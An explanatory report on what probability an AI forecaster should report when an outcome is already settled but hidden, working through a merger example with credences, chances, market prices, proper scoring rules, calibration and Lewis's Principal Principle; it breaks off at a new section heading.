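# What probability an AI forecaster should report when the outcome is partly settled but hidden

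## Three candidate answers to one forecasting question

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is. Weather services and bookmakers have long issued such forecasts. AI systems now issue them too, on questions from interest rates to ceasefires, and developers train and rank these systems largely by comparing their forecasts with what later happens.

In many real forecasting questions, part of the answer already exists but the forecaster cannot see it, unlike in the simplest cases, such as a coin toss that hasn't happened yet. A jury may have reached a verdict that the court will read out tomorrow, or a statistics office may have finished a count that it will publish on Friday. In such cases, "the right probability" can mean at least three different numbers, and people who build AI forecasters disagree about which one a system should learn to report.

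### A merger and a secret vote

Two companies have agreed to merge, and someone asks an AI forecaster whether the deal will close by 31 December. The deal needs approval from a regulator, which has already voted in secret and will announce the result later. The filings and news stories the forecaster has read support a probability of 0.7 that the vote was yes. If it was, the probability that the deal closes in time is 0.9 rather than 1, because financing can still fall through or paperwork can run late. If the vote was no, the companies can appeal, and the probability is 0.2. Traders, some of whom have heard something about the vote, buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the deal closes by the deadline. The contract costs 83 cents, but the forecaster has not seen this price.

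Start with what the forecaster can work out for itself. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the credence of interest is the one that the forecaster's evidence supports:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69

Evidence here means everything the forecaster has seen by the time it reports. A document that was publicly available online that day does not count if the forecaster never opened it. If the forecaster had read a leaked memo that left no doubt the vote was yes, the same sum would give 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.9.

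The second candidate is a chance, meaning a probability that exists in the world independently of anyone's beliefs. PhilPapers' *chance and objective probability*, an entry in an online index of philosophy, gives the example of a well-made die, which has a probability of one in six of landing on any given side. In the merger, the regulator's vote is a hidden state, meaning an already fixed fact that bears on the outcome but that the forecaster cannot see. The full-state chance is the probability that the merger closes given that hidden state. It is 0.9 if the regulator voted yes and 0.2 if it voted no, so it is not 0.69 in either case.

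The value depends on which facts the state includes. The state above includes only the vote. If it also included a lender's private decision to pull out of the deal, the value might drop from 0.9 to 0.3. If the state includes every physical detail of the world and physics is deterministic, the chance is 0 or 1, although some philosophers, including Gallow, defend chances in between even then.

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis imagines someone who remains certain that a coin has a 50% chance of heads, although it came up heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. Lewis argues that this person should have a credence of 50% in heads on the next toss, because the earlier tosses bear on it only through what they indicate about the chance. Likewise, a forecaster that knew the full-state chance of the merger to be 0.9 should have a credence of 0.9. Our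 forecaster doesn't know the full-state chance, so it averages the two possible chances, weighting each by the probability of the corresponding vote, which gives 0.69.

A forecaster can easily confuse the two numbers, for example by reasoning that the vote was probably yes and so reporting 0.9. But 0.9 is the probability of closing if the vote was yes, and on this evidence there is a 30% chance that it wasn't. The forum post *What's this probability you're reporting?* criticizes the similar habit of quoting a probability "according to my model", because the listener cannot tell what the number refers to, whereas a credence has a definite meaning and a well-developed theory of how to use it.

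That leaves the market price, 0.83. A contract that pays $1 if the event happens and costs 83 cents implies, on the usual reading, a probability of 83%. Most real mergers have no such contract, but the target company's shares can stand in for one. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, treat the share price as a mixture of what a share is worth if things go well for its holders and what it is worth if the deal collapses. For a cash offer of $50 (ignoring interest), a collapse value of $30 and a current share price of $46.60, the implied probability is

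(46.60 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.83

The $30 is an estimate, and Jajal and colleagues warn against treating the result as definitive. Their calculation also counts a higher rival bid as a good outcome for shareholders, so it does not quite measure the probability that this deal closes, let alone by a given date.

It matters that the forecaster has not seen the price, because a price it has seen becomes part of its evidence, which may then no longer support a credence of 0.69. Some designs supply the price deliberately. In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), researchers give a language model the market probability and text from before a company's earnings call, then ask it for a revised forecast. A model may revise very little. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger (2025) report that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 received market forecasts in its prompts,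 its own forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and it submitted the market's exact figure on 26 of 122 questions.

### Resolution, scores and calibration

The resolution is the official ruling on whether the event happened, coded 1 or 0. It follows the wording of the question, so if the companies complete their merger on 3 January, the question resolves to 0.

The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and resolution, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.69 scores (0.69 − 1)² = 0.0961 if the deal closes in time and (0.69 − 0)² = 0.4761 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

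The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never positive, and a score closer to zero is better. The forecast of 0.69 scores ln 0.69 = −0.371 if the deal closes and ln 0.31 = −1.171 if it does not.

| Forecast | Brier, deal closes | Brier, deal does not close | Log, deal closes | Log, deal does not close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
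| 0.69 (credence) | 0.096 | 0.476 | −0.371 | −1.171 |
| 0.90 (chance after a yes) | 0.010 | 0.810 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| 0.20 (chance after a no) | 0.640 | 0.040 | −1.609 | −0.223 |
| 0.83 (market price) | 0.029 | 0.689 | −0.186 | −1.772 |

The logarithmic score is much harsher on confident mistakes. A forecast of exactly 0 for an event that then happens scores minus infinity.

One resolution cannot show which forecast was right. If the deal closes, 0.9 scores better than 0.69, but a reckless forecast of 1 scores better than both. The two scores are useful because both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects to do best on average by reporting its credence.

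A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Imagine 100 mergers, each with a secret vote and evidence like that in the example. About 70 of the votes are yes, and 63 of those deals close in time. The other 30 are no, and 6 of those deals close. In all, 69 deals close, so a forecaster that reports 0.69 every time is well calibrated. A forecaster that reports 0.9 every time, because each vote was probably yes, is badly overconfident. But an insider who knows every vote, and reports 0.9 for the 70 deals and 0.2 for the other 30, is also well calibrated. We therefore can't tell from good calibration alone whether a forecaster was aiming at an outsider's credence or at the full-state chance.

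### How a language-model forecaster works

A language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text. To use one as a forecaster, a developer gives it the question, the rule for resolving it, today's date and retrieved news stories or filings. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. When the question resolves weeks or months later, a scoring rule scores that probability against the outcome. If the developer is training the model, the score serves as a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce reasoning that led to better scores.

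Systems differ mainly in how they gather evidence. In the simplest systems, the developer assembles the evidence in advance. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model that writes its own search queries, opens the articles it selects and runs small programs to do arithmetic. The model forecasts each question afresh on several dates before the resolution, and each forecast is scored separately against the final outcome. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), the model makes four separate attempts at each question, and training favours those with a logarithmic score above the average of the four. For real mergers, Jajal and colleagues use twelve specialised agents to research matters such as financing, shareholders and regulatory risk. Another model then produces five forecasts from the agents' findings, and the system takes the median.

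Training on past events risks leakage, in which evidence from after the forecast date reaches the model. A January story headlined "Merger completed" would give away the answer to the December question. Developers therefore try to limit the search to documents from before the forecast date and to use questions that resolved after the model's training text ends.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that the accuracy of several AI forecasters is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

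No one in this process ever observes a full-state chance. The developer sees the documents, the model's forecast, perhaps a market price, and eventually the outcome, recorded as 1 or 0. Even if the regulator later publishes its vote, 0.9 and 0.2 remain estimates.

### Which number developers aim at

Levy (2025), in the Oxford master's-level thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, argues that a model should ideally predict an event's "aleatoric uncertainty", the randomness that no further knowledge could remove. Levy contrasts this with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from things one does not know but could know in principle, such as how many sides a die has. Uncertainty about the secret vote is epistemic, because someone in the building knows the result. Only what happens after the vote is still random, so on a strict reading of Levy's ideal, the model should report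 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the result.

Levy does not hold to the strict reading, however. Because the underlying probability is usually unknowable, Levy's thesis instead uses prices from the prediction market Polymarket, on the assumption that a price approximates the "true aleatoric probability of the event given information available online". Conditioning on information available online changes the target, because the resulting probability cannot depend on a vote that nobody has leaked. It is much closer to a well-informed credence than to a full-state chance.

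A similar ambiguity runs through Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. They call the quantity to estimate the "hidden probability" and illustrate it with a space launch that depends on an earlier test. If π is the probability that the test succeeds, β the probability of a successful launch after a good test and α the probability after a bad one, then

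hidden probability = (1 − π)α + πβ

With π = 0.7, β = 0.9 and α = 0.2, this is the same sum as in the merger example and gives 0.69. But in their example the test still lies ahead when someone asks the question, so one can treat π as a real chance. In the merger example the vote is already over, so 0.7 describes only what an outsider can tell about it. Lee and colleagues define the hidden probability relative to the "initial situation". The answer is 0.9 or 0.2 if that situation includes the sealed vote, and 0.69 if it includes only what a forecaster could have found out.

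Other recent work defines the target by evidence from the start. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as reporting the probability of the event given the information available before the forecast date, and it allows forecasts to depend only on that information. Ye and colleagues distinguish two such targets. The first is the best possible forecast given every document in the archive up to that date. The second is the best possible forecast given only what the model found and read, which is 0.69 in the merger example. The information gap is the expected score a forecaster loses by missing available evidence, and the reporting gap is the loss from reporting a number other than the one its evidence supports. Neither target requires the forecaster to know the vote, as long as no document in the archive reveals it.

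Levy trains and grades models on market prices, so the correct answer for the merger would be 0.83 whether or not the deal closed. Jajal and colleagues train on a blend of price and resolution, with the price given no more than 30% of the weight. Lee and colleagues recommend using both, because a single resolution is a very noisy signal of the hidden probability and a model that learns only from prices will struggle to do better than the market.

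ForecastBench, the institute's public ranking of AI forecasters, uses the market price as a benchmark. On a market question, its main leaderboard subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's Brier score (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). A forecast of 0.69 on the merger would score 0.096 − 0.029 = 0.067, worse than the market, if the deal closed, and 0.476 − 0.689 = −0.213, better than the market, if it did not. The amount subtracted does not depend on what the forecaster reports, so a forecaster optimizing its expected score has no more reason to report 0.83 than it had under the plain Brier score.

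## What a proper scoring rule rewards

Weather forecasters had to ask what a score rewards long before AI developers did. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) describes forecasters who "hedge" because working out which forecast will score well is often easier than working out the weather. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would give them no reason to hedge, and proposed the squared error now called the Brier score.

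The paper scores ten rain forecasts, made for ten occasions, three of which had rain. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the Brier scores used elsewhere in this report. The ten forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell wet days from dry ones would have done best by saying 30% every time, which would have scored 0.42. Saying 20% every time would have scored 0.44, and saying 0% every time would have scored 0.60. Brier remarks that forecasters who report only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them are "fooling nobody" but themselves.

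### The expected Brier score

Write q for the credence that the evidence supports and p for the number the forecaster reports. On this evidence the event happens with probability q, and the Brier score is then (1 − p)². It fails to happen with probability 1 − q, and the score is then p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Multiplying out and cancelling the two qp² terms leaves

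q − 2pq + p²

Adding and subtracting q² gives

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which depends only on the evidence. The penalty (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting q. Small errors add very little to the expected score. A report that is off by 0.01 adds 0.0001, and one that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01.

The q(1 − q) part makes a Brier score hard to interpret on its own. It is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as q approaches 0 or 1, so a forecaster can get a low average just by answering easy questions. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an article in the forecasting site Metaculus's journal, describes a hypothetical oracle with an impressive Brier score of 0.085. Even an ideal forecaster would get that score only on lopsided questions, with probabilities of around 91% or 9%.

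The penalty can also be expressed in money. Suppose a trader is offered the $1 merger contract at a random price between zero and $1, and buys whenever the price is below the forecaster's reported probability. The evidence makes the contract worth 69 cents. If the forecaster reports 0.9, the trader also buys at prices between 69 and 90 cents, and overpays. Averaged over all possible prices, the expected loss is 0.21²/2, or about 2.2 cents, which is half the Brier penalty of 0.0441. A report that is too low also costs the trader money, because the trader passes up some contracts priced below 69 cents.

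### The logarithmic score, and reports near 0 and 1

The expected logarithmic score is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Higher is better here, so the best report is at the top of the curve. The slope, which is the rate at which the expected score changes as p rises, is

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p) / (p(1 − p))

The slope is positive while p is below q and negative once p is above it, so the expected score peaks at p = q. A forecaster that reports some other number loses, on average,

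q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) give the standard modern account of such scores in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*. In a 2005 technical report version of the paper, they trace the logarithmic score back at least to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good.

Both rules favour the same report, but they price mistakes very differently near 0 and 1.

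| Credence | Report | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.491 | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | infinite |

In the top two rows, the report is too low by 0.009, so the Brier penalty is the same. The logarithmic penalty is about 87 times larger for the rare event, because the report there is wrong by a factor of ten.

Building on work by Mark Schervish, Gneiting and Raftery describe a scoring rule by the weight it gives to different decision thresholds, such as the price at which the trader stops buying. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50 cents and about 101 at one cent. A developer who needs a forecaster to tell a one-in-a-hundred event from a one-in-a-thousand event therefore has a reason to choose the logarithmic score,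 but one confident mistake can outweigh a thousand good forecasts in the average.

The Brier penalty for misreporting is also symmetric. Reporting 0.9 with a credence of 0.69 adds 0.0441 to the expected loss, and so does reporting 0.69 with a credence of 0.9. Under the logarithmic score, the overconfident report adds 0.167 and the underconfident one 0.126. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) recounts Leonard Savage's 1971 proof that, for yes-or-no events, only the quadratic rule has this symmetry. The Brier score is a version of that rule.

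Programmers sometimes set a floor under the logarithmic score because software cannot handle an infinite penalty. Ye and colleagues show that the floor makes the score improper. Suppose the program treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, and the forecaster's credence is 0.0005. If the event happens, reports of 0.0005 and 0 both score ln 0.001. If it does not happen, the honest report scores ln 0.9995, or about −0.0005, while a report of 0 scores 0. The forecaster's expected score is therefore slightly better with a report of 0 than with an honest one. The Brier score needs no floor, and Ye and colleagues use it in their main experiments.

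### Why some reasonable-looking scores fail

It is easy to invent a score that rewards exaggeration. One natural idea is to pay the forecaster the probability it gave to whatever happened. For the merger the expected payment is

0.69p + 0.31(1 − p) = 0.31 + 0.38p

This rises with p, so the best report is 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn against this linear score, which they call improper "despite its intuitive appeal". Another score awards a point when the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens. On the merger, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 both earn 0.69 points on average. This score is proper because no report does better on average than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because many dishonest reports do equally well. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper, meaning that only the honest report gets the best average score.

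A picture shows what separates the strictly proper rules from the rest. Take the negative of the Brier score, so that higher is better, and plot an honest forecaster's expected reward against its credence q. The result is the curve −q(1 − q), a bowl that touches zero at both ends and sinks to −0.25 in the middle. Now take a forecaster that reports 0.9 whatever its evidence. Its reward is −0.01 if the event happens and −0.81 if not, so its expected reward lies on a straight line:

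−0.81 + 0.80q

The line touches the bowl at q = 0.9 and lies below it everywhere else. At q = 0.69 the line is at −0.258 and the bowl at −0.2139, so the forecaster loses 0.0441, which is again the penalty (0.9 − 0.69)².

Any smooth bowl-shaped curve produces a strictly proper rule in this way, with one straight line for each possible report. Apart from some technical exceptions, every strictly proper rule also comes from such a curve. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave the first general characterisation of this kind in 1956, for events with finitely many outcomes, and Savage used proper scoring rules in 1971 as a foundation for subjective probability theory. Gneiting and Raftery extended the characterisation to more general kinds of outcome.

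### The merger's expected scores

The table below applies both formulas to the merger. In every row except the last, the forecaster has only its original evidence, which does not include the market price.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (credence) | 0.2139 | −0.619 |
| 0.83 (market price) | 0.2335 | −0.678 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | −0.693 |
| 0.90 (chance after a yes) | 0.2580 | −0.787 |
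| 1 | 0.3100 | minus infinity |
| 0.20 (chance after a no) | 0.4540 | −1.180 |
| 0.90 or 0.20, after seeing the vote | 0.1110 | −0.378 |

Reporting 0.9, the chance of the event if the vote was yes, the likelier case, does worse on average than reporting 0.5. If the vote was yes, 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.09, against 0.1341 for 0.69. If the vote was no, 0.9 has an expected score of 0.65, against 0.4001 for 0.69. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.69 therefore improves the expected score by 0.0441 with probability 0.7 and worsens it by 0.2499 with probability 0.3, so it does worse on average.

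Someone who had seen the vote would report the same 0.9 after a yes, but would switch to 0.2 after a no. The expected score is then

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.111

which is about half the outsider's 0.2139. So a proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for learning the hidden state, and penalises it for reporting as if it had learned the hidden state when it has not.

### What more information is worth

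Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove the general version of this result in *The role of the information set for forecasting*. Suppose a forecaster's report can depend only on a given set of information. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the report with the best expected score is the conditional probability of the event given everything in that set. Adding information to the set never makes the best expected score worse.

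Suppose that a local newspaper has published the recommendation that the regulator's staff made before the vote. On the evidence so far, there is a 75% probability that the staff recommended approval. If they did, the probability of a yes vote is 0.8, and if they advised against the deal, it is 0.4. These figures average out to the original 0.7. A forecaster that reads the article should therefore report one of two numbers:

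- After a favourable recommendation: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76
- After an unfavourable one: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

Its expected Brier score is

0.75 × 0.76 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.1992

The article is worth 0.0147 in expected score, because the forecaster without it averages 0.2139. Seeing the vote itself would be worth 0.1029.

Holzmann and Eulert showed that extra information leaves the best expected score unchanged only if it leaves the conditional probability unchanged. Examples of information that doesn't change the probability are a second newspaper's reprint of filings the forecaster has already read and the time of day at which the regulator voted, assuming the time is unrelated to how the vote went.

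The theorem is about the best use of information, and a real forecaster can use it badly. Suppose ours reads the article and overreacts, reporting 0.95 after a favourable recommendation and 0.2 after an unfavourable one. Its expected score is 0.2459, which is worse than if it had not read the article and had reported 0.69. Holzmann and Eulert therefore limit their result to what they call ideal forecasts. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) gives a similar theorem for comparing two people, and assumes that both start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either learns anything. Without a condition of this kind, a well-informed forecaster can easily score worse than someone who knows much less but has better judgement.

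### Why calibration does not fix the target

The outsider always reports 0.69, the insider reports 0.9 or 0.2, and a careful reader of the newspaper article reports 0.76 or 0.48. All three are well calibrated, so calibration does not distinguish them, but their expected Brier scores are 0.2139, 0.1110 and 0.1992 respectively.

Financial regulators face the same difficulty. A bank's "value at risk" is a loss it expects to exceed only rarely, say on 1% of days. Regulators can test this estimate by counting how often losses exceed it. Holzmann and Eulert point out that a correctly specified method passes this test whether it uses recent market conditions or ignores them and relies on long-run averages. Comparing their average scores can distinguish the two methods.

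Calibrated forecasters differ in what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, the degree to which forecasts concentrate on particular outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, sharp forecasts are those close to 0 or 1. A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p) over its reports, so it improves as the reports get closer to 0 or 1. Brier noted in 1950 that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones are generally near the extremes. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) shows that if two forecasts are both calibrated and one is more spread out in a particular mathematical sense, that one has the better expected score under a class of scoring rules. This holds even when neither forecaster knows everything the other knows.

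Gneiting and Raftery endorse maximising sharpness subject to calibration. With unlimited information, a forecaster pursuing that goal would go beyond the full-state chance and report only ones and zeros, because it would know every outcome in advance. Its calibration would be perfect and its Brier score would be zero. Limited evidence keeps the report at 0.69. A forecaster that cannot see the vote cannot sort the mergers into a 0.9 group and a 0.2 group, and it loses its calibration if it makes its reports more extreme anyway.

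The Metaculus post considers comparing a forecaster's actual score with the score it should expect if all its stated probabilities are right. This does not solve the problem either. A large difference reveals over- or underconfidence, but a forecaster can get a perfect match by answering 50% to every question, since it then expects a Brier score of 0.25 and always receives it.

### Information gap and reporting gap

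A forecaster that searches for its own evidence can miss a relevant newspaper article or misjudge what it finds. Ye and colleagues, whose AlphaBet system does such searches, prove that a proper score penalises both failures. Let a be the best forecast from the whole archive at the forecast date, q the best forecast from what the model retrieved, and p the model's report. Maximising the expected score is the same as minimising the expected sum of the information gap, between a and q, and the reporting gap, between q and p (Proposition 1). The sum is zero only if all three numbers agree at every forecast date.

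For the Brier score the proof is short. The penalty for reporting p when the archive supports a is (a − p)², which expands to

(a − q)² + (q − p)² + 2(a − q)(q − p)

The model cannot determine what the unread part of the archive contains. But across all the possibilities consistent with what it has read, weighted by probability, a must average to q, just as 0.76 and 0.48 average to 0.69. The difference a − q therefore averages zero, so the last term disappears, leaving the information gap (a − q)² plus the reporting gap (q − p)².

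Suppose the newspaper article is in the archive, but the model never opens it and reports 0.9 because the vote was probably yes.

| | Staff recommended approval (75%) | Staff advised against (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best forecast from the archive, a | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Information gap, (a − 0.69)² | 0.0049 | 0.0441 | 0.0147 |
| Reporting gap, (0.69 − 0.9)² | 0.0441 | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
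| Total penalty, (a − 0.9)² | 0.0196 | 0.1764 | 0.0588 |

The gaps add up to the total in the average, but not in either of the first two columns. The model's expected score of 0.2580 consists of 0.1992, the best anyone could do with this archive, plus 0.0147 for the unread article and 0.0441 for the bad report. Ye and colleagues use the two-sided form of the Brier score, as Brier did, so all these figures would be twice as large in their units.

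In this case, better judgement would help the model three times as much as better searching. Even a model that judged and searched perfectly would average 0.1992, not the insider's 0.1110, because nothing in the archive reveals the vote.

The total score can improve even when one of the two gaps grows. Suppose training turns this model into the overreacting reader described above, which opens the article and then reports 0.95 or 0.2. Its information gap falls from 0.0147 to zero, while its reporting gap rises from 0.0441 to 0.0467. The expected score improves from 0.2580 to 0.2459, although the model has become slightly worse at judging evidence. A developer cannot detect this from the score alone, because neither a nor q is observable on real questions. Ye and colleagues had to swap evidence between models to find out which skill had improved in AlphaBet.

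By the same proposition, one resolution can train forecasts made on different dates. Suppose the model forecasts the merger in October, before the regulator publishes its vote, and again in December, after the regulator has announced a yes. If the deal closes, both forecasts are scored against 1. But averaged over many such mergers, the October reports score best at 0.69 and the December reports at 0.9, because each report can depend only on the evidence available at its own date.

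### What the result assumes

Honest reporting is optimal only under certain conditions, and a training set-up can violate them.

The first is the absence of leakage, which Ye and colleagues state in two parts. What the model retrieves must contain no information about the outcome beyond what was in the archive at the forecast date. A web page updated after the merger closed would break this condition. The model's report must also contain no information about the outcome beyond what the model retrieved. A model that remembers the outcome from its training text would break this condition even if its search tool worked perfectly.

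The forecaster must also care only about its expected score. Its utility must be linear in the score, so that an improvement of 0.1 is worth the same whether the forecaster is doing well or badly. Bickel notes that with any other utility, reporting its true probability may no longer be the forecaster's best choice. For example, a contest that rewards only the winner can encourage a forecaster to report a more extreme probability than it believes, for a better chance at the top score.

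Finally, the report must not influence the event. Ye and colleagues assume that the questions, the archive and the outcomes would be the same whatever the forecaster did. In the merger, the vote has already taken place, so no forecast can change it. But the financing is still open, and a lender who reads the forecast could pull out because of it.

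## Whether a settled event can have a chance between 0 and 1

A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting its credence, but the forecaster still has to work out what that credence should be. Many philosophers hold that credence should match known chance, so someone who knows an event has a 90% chance of happening should be 90% confident that it will. This is hard to apply to the merger because the regulator has already voted, so perhaps the chance of a yes vote is now either 0 or 1. If the laws of physics also fix everything that will happen by 31 December, the same is true of the deal closing.

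### Four questions about a coin

*A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* opens with a questionnaire about a coin that someone will toss at noon. Lewis's answer to the first two questions, as in the case of the 86 heads, is that if you are sure the chance of heads is 50%, you should be 50% confident of heads, whatever the earlier tosses showed.

Lewis next supposes that it is afternoon and a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin fell heads. You still know that the chance of heads was 50% just before noon, but your credence should now be "not far short of 100%". Unlike the record of earlier tosses, the witness's report is about the noon toss itself, so it can change your credence without changing your view of the chance.

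In the last question you have no such report, but you are unsure what the chance is. You have a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, a credence of 22% that it is 35%, and a credence of 51% that it is 80%. Lewis weights each possible chance by your credence in it:

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.135 + 0.077 + 0.408 = 0.62

You should be 62% confident of heads, even though you are certain that the chance of heads is not 62%. The merger forecaster's 0.69 is the same kind of average, and the forecaster also knows that the chance given the vote is not 0.69.

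### The Principal Principle

Lewis generalises these answers into a rule called the Principal Principle. Let C be a reasonable initial credence function, meaning a set of degrees of belief that a reasonable person could hold before seeing any evidence. Let X be the proposition that the chance of some event A, at a given time, is x. Let E be any further evidence that is compatible with X and is "admissible" at that time. Then

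C(A given X and E) = x

Evidence is admissible if it affects your credence in the outcome only by affecting your credence about the chance. Lewis compares such evidence to fingerprints on a trigger, which add nothing to the case against a suspect once everyone agrees that the suspect fired the gun. The record of earlier tosses is admissible before noon, but the witness's report of the result is not. The principle would be useless if no evidence were admissible and contradictory if all evidence were, so it matters a great deal which evidence counts as admissible.

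Lewis does not define admissible information exactly, but names two kinds that are generally admissible. One is information about how chances depend on history, such as the fact that coins of a certain shape have a 50% chance of heads. The other is history up to the time in question. Lewis includes "every detail" of the coin, the tosser and their surroundings, "no matter how hard it might be to discover", and much of the later debate depends on that clause.

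The principle constrains what you should believe on the supposition that the chance has a certain value. It does not require you to match the actual chance, whatever it is. Lewis calls that reading absurd, because it would require you to be 50% confident of heads whenever the coin is in fact fair, even if you had good reason to think it was biased. If the regulator voted yes and the chance of closing is in fact 0.9, a forecaster that cannot see the vote can report 0.69 without violating the principle.

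### Whether the vote still has a chance

On Lewis's view, chances change as events unfold. If you enter a labyrinth at 11:00 and toss a coin at every fork, your chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, fall to 26% by 11:30 after some unlucky turns, and rise to 78% by 11:45. If you reach the centre at 11:49, that chance is 100% from then on. Each new chance is the old one updated on everything that has happened in between.

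Suppose that the regulator's vote really was a matter of chance, with a 70% chance of a yes, and that the only news after it is the regulator's announcement and the closing itself. The chance of closing and the outsider's credence then come apart for a while:

| Moment | Chance of closing, on Lewis's view | Outsider's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vote | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| After a secret yes | 0.90 | 0.69 |
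| After the regulator announces the yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After the companies announce that the deal has closed | 1 | 1 |

Lewis derives the claim that "what's past is no longer chancy" from the Principal Principle. Suppose the chance of a yes vote were still 0.7 the day after the vote came out yes. The result is already past, so it counts as admissible evidence. The principle would then require a credence of 0.7 in a yes vote, given that the vote was yes. But anyone's credence in a yes, given a yes, is 1, so the chance must also be 1.

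Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, rejects the step in this argument where the vote's result becomes admissible. The result bears directly on whether the vote was yes, not by way of any chance, so by Lewis's own description of admissible evidence it should be inadmissible, whatever the date. If the result is inadmissible, there is no contradiction. Hoefer therefore prefers to say that a fair coin tossed yesterday had a one-half chance of heads and still does, even for someone who has since learned that it fell tails.

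Hoefer's example closely resembles a sealed vote. Hoefer tosses a coin, writes the result on a slip of paper and offers you a bet on it the next day. If you believe the coin was fair and know nothing else, you should be 50% confident of heads and willing to bet on either side. The bet would be a mistake only if you let Hoefer, who has seen the result, choose the side. Lewis would say that the chance of heads is by now either 0 or 1, and that you should be 50% confident of each, which also gives a credence of 50% in heads. Hoefer acknowledges this but thinks the extra step is unnecessary.

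### Why determinism seems to leave only 0 and 1

The argument from the past applies to the vote but not to the closing, which still depends on lenders and paperwork. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, the closing is settled too, because the state of the world this morning and the laws of nature already fix whether the lender will pay.

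In a postscript to the 1980 paper, Lewis writes that reconciling chance with determinism "can't be done". The philosopher Karl Popper agreed. Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, notes that neither gave much of a reason and suggests one for them. If determinism is true, a being that knew the laws and the complete initial state of the universe could work out every later event. There would be no further fact for a probability to describe, so probabilities could only measure the ignorance of beings who know less.

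Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues in more detail that a quantity must have certain connections to credence, possibility, time, intrinsicness, lawhood and causation to count as chance, and that in a deterministic world only a function that assigns only zeros and ones can have them. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, disagrees with the conclusion. Glynn identifies the connections to credence, possibility and lawhood as the three that chances between 0 and 1 are supposed to break.

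Suppose determinism is true and the deal is going to close, but someone says its chance of closing is 0.9. The argument from credence uses a second version of Lewis's Principal Principle, which equates an event's chance at a time with the credence a reasonable person would have after learning the complete history up to then and the complete theory of how chance depends on history. Schaffer's version replaces that theory with the laws of nature. Anyone who knew all this could deduce that the deal will close and would have a credence of 1, so the chance must be 1.

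According to the argument from possibility, if the deal has a 10% chance of failing, it should be possible for it to fail given the actual laws and history. Under determinism, these allow only one outcome. Lawhood raises a similar problem, because a chance is supposed to follow from the laws together with history, and deterministic laws and history imply only that the deal will close.

Schaffer sees no such conflict over the other three connections: chances concern the future, exact duplicates of a set-up have the same chances, and a chance that helps explain how a cause led to its effect must concern something that happens between the two.

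Schaffer also worries that setting one's credence by a chance between 0 and 1 could lead one to accept "bets one knows are doomed". Someone who knew the deal was bound to collapse would be foolish to pay 60 cents for the $1 contract just because the chance of closing was 0.69.

### Chances that the sciences use anyway

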